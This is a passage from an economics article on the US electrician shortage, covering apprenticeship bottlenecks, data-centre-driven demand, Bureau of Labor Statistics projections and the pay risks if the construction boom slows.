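High pay attracts recruits, but training an electrician takes four or five years. Someone who begins an apprenticeship at the end of 2026 will qualify in 2030 or 2031.

Applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, according to National Electrical Contractors Association figures reported by Fore. Many applicants will not get in, because there are far fewer places. The electrical course at a community college in southern Wyoming has a waiting list. Morrow expected to train at least 100 new apprentices a year there until 2030.

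The number of trainees has risen more slowly than the number of applicants. Registered construction apprentices increased by 28% in the five years to 2025. Employers decide how many apprentices to take on, and each one needs a qualified worker nearby, so a shortage of qualified electricians also limits how fast firms can train new ones. Wristen said the first four or five months with each new apprentice brought costly mistakes.

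States can find qualified workers faster by recruiting from one another. Texas, for example, has made it easier for electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work in Texas. This may hold down pay in Texas, but it doesn't increase the number of electricians nationwide and could raise pay in the states they leave.

The evidence that new recruits are escaping from office work that AI can do is mostly about intentions. In a 2025 survey by the job site FlexJobs, 62% of white-collar workers said they would leave for a trade if it offered better stability and pay, according to Fortune. A high figure is unsurprising given that condition. Another survey found that about a quarter of Generation Z, the group born from the late 1990s, were seriously considering a trade or already pursuing one. That figure combines the two groups, although only those already pursuing a trade add to the supply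 of workers.

There is less evidence of what people have actually done. Brian Huff, who runs a for-profit training company in Illinois and Missouri, said that enrolment in its electrical courses had risen by more than 400% in four years, to nearly 400 students. The average student was in their mid to late twenties and had tried something else first. That could have been an office job under threat from AI, but it could as easily have been work in a warehouse or a restaurant. The falling age of workers in ADP's records shows that young people are entering the trades or that older ones are leaving, but the records don't show what the newcomers would otherwise have done.

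Researchers could test this directly, because the household survey covers many of the same people a year apart. They could count how many moved from highly exposed office jobs into a trade or an apprenticeship, and check whether that number rose as AI spread. School leavers who avoid office work would be harder to identify, because nobody records which careers they decided against.

Up to 2.1 million skilled trade jobs could go unfilled by 2030, according to a report by the property firm JLL cited in *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026). That is about a fifth of all current jobs in construction, installation, maintenance and repair. If employers were heading for a gap of that size, we would expect them to be raising wages quickly. Construction wages are rising by about 3% a year, which suggests that many employers would like more workers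 at roughly the current wage but are not willing to pay much more.

Apprentices who join during a boom can lower pay after it ends. Suppose a region has 1,000 electricians, and data centres create work for another 200. Contractors cover the extra work for four years with overtime and travelling crews while they train 200 local apprentices. The building then stops as the apprentices qualify, leaving 1,200 electricians and work for 1,000. If a 1% cut in pay creates about 1% more work, pay has to fall by about 17% before everyone has a job. If half of the new electricians move away or leave the trade, the fall is about 9%.

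A steady flow of former office workers into the trade would have a similar effect even if the building continued, because there would be more electricians but no more wiring to do. Licences and limited training places would slow that flow, but they would also keep some people who lost office jobs out of the trade they had been advised to join.

### The official forecast

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of electricians' jobs will grow by 9%, from 821,000 in 2025 to 896,900 in 2035, compared with 6% for all construction trades and 3% for all occupations. In explaining electricians' job growth, the Bureau emphasises power supply more than data-centre buildings. It expects AI and data centres to raise demand for electricity, which will require electricians to connect new power sources and help upgrade the grid.

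The projection also includes about 72,700 openings a year, but the 75,900 additional jobs account for only about 7,600 of them. The other nine-tenths arise when electricians retire or move to other work. An older projection of roughly 81,000 openings a year still circulates, for example on the website of ServiceTitan, which sells software to contractors. The official projection has therefore fallen by about a tenth during the boom.

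Industry forecasts are much higher. Fore reported projections that the country will need more than 300,000 additional electricians over the next decade, four times the growth that the Bureau expects. However, the industry estimates how many electricians it would take to meet hopes for AI, while the Bureau estimates how many jobs will exist.

To make its projection, the Bureau first estimates the size of the labour force and the economy ten years ahead. It then estimates how much people and firms will spend on each kind of product, including buildings, and how many workers each industry will need to meet that demand. Finally, it divides each industry's jobs among occupations according to the current mix. Analysts adjust the mix if they expect technology or working methods to change it.

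Small adjustments in that last step matter a good deal. In an industry with a million workers, half of them electricians, growth of 6.6% (the rate the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected for electrical contractors from 2023 to 2033) would add 33,000 electricians' jobs if electricians kept their half. If factory-made wiring reduced their share to 48%, it would add only about 12,000. The Bureau generally assumes that technology will keep changing jobs much as it has in the past, so the projection would not include a sudden advance in robots that could work on building sites.

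The method also assumes full employment in the final year. The Bureau doesn't try to predict booms and slumps, which is reasonable for most occupations but a serious limitation for construction.

The Bureau's method badly overestimated the number of electricians' jobs in a decade that ended in a building slump, but did well in one that began with a slump. It projected that their jobs would grow by about 17% between 2000 and 2010, from 698,000 to 819,000. After the housing crash there were only 577,000 in 2010, 30% fewer than projected. From that low starting point, the Bureau projected growth of 23% by 2020, and the actual increase was about 26%. The current projection starts from 2025, in the middle of a data-centre boom, so the earlier miss is the more worrying precedent.

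### If the building slows

A construction boom can reverse quickly, as the one in factory building recently did. Spending on new manufacturing plants began to fall in 2024 and in June 2026 was 22% lower than a year earlier, according to KPMG. Data centre projects took on some of the workers.

It is less clear where the workers building data centres would find other work. Burns & McDonnell, an engineering firm, reported that an index of planned commercial projects rose by 13.8% in the year to July 2026, but would have fallen by 16.2% without data centres. Pigott expected electrical contractors' total revenue to fall by 1.1% in 2026 even with the boom.

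Maleyev, a senior economist at KPMG, saw the greater risk in 2028 and later. Developers face long waits for grid connections, rising energy costs and closer scrutiny from states such as Texas and Ohio, and three-quarters of voters say they don't want a data centre in their community. Hsu (2026) reported in *Union electricians welcome data center boom* that this opposition has put residents in conflict with union electricians, who have had plenty of work and overtime from the boom. If a slowdown began in 2028, most of today's new apprentices would not yet have qualified.

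If data-centre construction halved and nothing replaced it, electrical contractors across the country would lose perhaps 3% to 5% of their revenue. That loss would be much smaller than in the housing crash, which put more than a quarter of full-time electricians out of work. A wider slump would do more damage, because it would also cut the hospital, office and housing work that electricians normally fall back on. Nearly a quarter of the IBEW's construction members were out of work during the recession that began in 2008.

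Places with several large projects would suffer more. Electricians can find work at power stations, on military bases or on the grid, but often have to leave home for it. Payne expected a new nuclear plant in western Wyoming to need 500 to 800 electricians, which would help anyone willing to move there. A finished data centre would permanently employ only a small part of the crew that built it.

Overtime and travel allowances would probably disappear first. If the electrician in the table above went back to a 40-hour week near home at the same $42 an hour, their yearly income would fall from $280,700 to $84,000, but the employer survey of basic wage rates would show no change.
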